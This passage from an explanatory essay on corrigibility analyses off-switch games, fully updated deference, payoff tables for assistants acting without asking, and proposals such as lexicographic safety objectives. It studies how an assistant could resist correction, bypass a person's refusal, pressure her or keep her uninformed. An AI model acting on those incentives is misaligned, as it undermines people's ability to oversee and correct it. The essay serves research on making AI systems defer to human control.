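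The problem is hard to avoid through design. If the assistant believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about what they want, it won't learn too much from watching them, but it also has no reason to obey when they tell it to stop. If it instead has doubts that no evidence could resolve, it will eventually act on the average of the remaining possibilities, which amounts to having a fixed objective.

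Hadfield-Menell said in the interview with Filan that an assistant doesn't need an off switch if it started from the right assumptions and has truly resolved its uncertainty. He also noted that people's preferences may change, so the assistant may always have more to learn.

This is a good answer if the assistant has learned the right objective. But an assistant whose hypotheses exclude the truth can also become certain, as De Peuter and Kaski's overconfident assistant nearly did. So the problem of fully updated deference is largely the problem Carey described, though a capable assistant may also resist correction before it has finished learning. Uncertainty could still provide some protection early on, while the assistant still has a lot to learn that only the person can tell it.

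### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still treats the person as perfectly rational and as sharing the assistant's goal.

In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is of an older or newer type, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

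| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns them an average of 1 point. They average 1.75 points if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The user then knows that a question means the code is newer, and she again allows it only on version 2.0. However, the assistant now sometimes runs code that she would have stopped.

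It might seem that a better-informed person would get more deference. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In another version of the game, there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She allows the code on version 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, for an average of 1 point. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. She then refuses only on version 1.0, which raises the average to 1.33. If the assistant still asked every time, the average would be 1.17, because she wouldn't know which type of code she was approving.

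In both games, the assistant's silence serves the person's goal only if the payoffs describe everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that they may not. She might mind a crash more than the payoffs reflect, or want a say in what runs on her computer.

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to tell the person what type of code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, because in some games adding just one message to the set the assistant can send changes the best strategy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

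They leave open how often such games arise in practice. They also assume that asking is free and that the two interact only once.

### What changes if the assistant can only advise

An adviser can't act alone. If the traveller refuses the boat tour, she doesn't go, even if the assistant is certain she would enjoy it, has the wrong hypotheses, or attributes her refusal to a bias. For someone worried about Carey's sign error, this limit is a much better safeguard than uncertainty because it doesn't depend on the assistant's beliefs.

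The assistant still has an incentive to get around her refusal, though. If she errs 20 percent of the time, the value of suggesting the tour is 1.58, while the value of acting alone would be 1.95. An adviser that could get her to accept every suggestion would also achieve 1.95, so it would gain as much by pressuring her as an acting assistant would by ignoring her choice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that, in general, an agent with a settled goal has a standing incentive to make people less inclined to veto its actions.

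An adviser may also gain by keeping someone uninformed, as in the games that Emmons and colleagues studied. Garber and colleagues found that the same can happen when a person doesn't consider what she can infer from the assistant's decision to consult her.

Still, pressuring a person is harder for an assistant than blocking its off switch. The person may resist or ask someone else, and others can check the conversation if she keeps it. These are weak safeguards for someone who approves whatever the assistant proposes.

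The adviser must also be unable to act. If an assistant can use the traveller's booking account and has only a policy of asking first, it is an adviser only while it follows that policy. It then needs a reason to follow the policy, which is the problem the off-switch game was supposed to solve.

### Making deference a requirement

Filan told Hadfield-Menell that he was nervous about "calculated deference", in which an assistant decides each time whether to obey. He hoped for an assistant that would do what he asked even if it thought the request was a bad idea. Several recent proposals try to achieve this without relying on uncertainty.

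*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, gives an assistant five separate objectives in strict order of priority:

1. defer to the person;
2. keep the off switch accessible;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid large side effects;
5. do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. Suppose the task can earn at most 1 point and deferring is worth 10. Ignoring the traveller then loses more points than it can gain, however sure the assistant is that she would enjoy the boat tour. Nayebi proves that an assistant with these objectives accepts correction in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, and extends the guarantees to tasks with many steps.

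The proof doesn't require uncertainty about the person's preferences, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference. But someone still has to define deference correctly and build an assistant with these objectives. A sign error in the first objective would be as bad as the one in Carey's example, although programmers may find it easier to check a few fixed rules than a description of everything a person might want.

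Benavoli and colleagues list the conditions a good solution should meet: people can switch the assistant off, the assistant neither blocks the switch nor presses it itself, and it otherwise does its job well. The last condition is needed because an assistant that did nothing would meet the others.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Max Harms goes further than Nayebi and proposes training an AI system with corrigibility, its willingness to accept correction, as its only goal. Harms thinks adding corrigibility to another goal, such as curing cancer, is fragile because the other goal creates reasons to resist correction. A system with corrigibility as its only goal would still do useful work, but only because the people in charge asked for it.

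Other researchers focus on when an assistant should ask. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the assistant and the person learn this together, and the assistant doesn't have to infer what the person wants. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides and a penalty for each question and each check. In one of its cases, an assistant that asks about everything does worse than one that asks only when it has seen a warning sign. If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell from a question that anything is wrong, and may stop good proposals along with bad ones.

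A strictly deferential assistant must also accept mistaken refusals. The assistant that is 99 percent sure about the boat tour would wait for the traveller's approval, leaving her worse off by 0.37 on average. The self-driving car would have to obey the toddler, unless its designers had specified whose orders count.

An assistant that must defer can act only if the person agrees, so it also has an adviser's incentive to influence the person's decision. Nayebi's third objective would help by ruling out lies, but it would still allow persuasion by true statements, such as the remark about the hotel that persuaded the baker.
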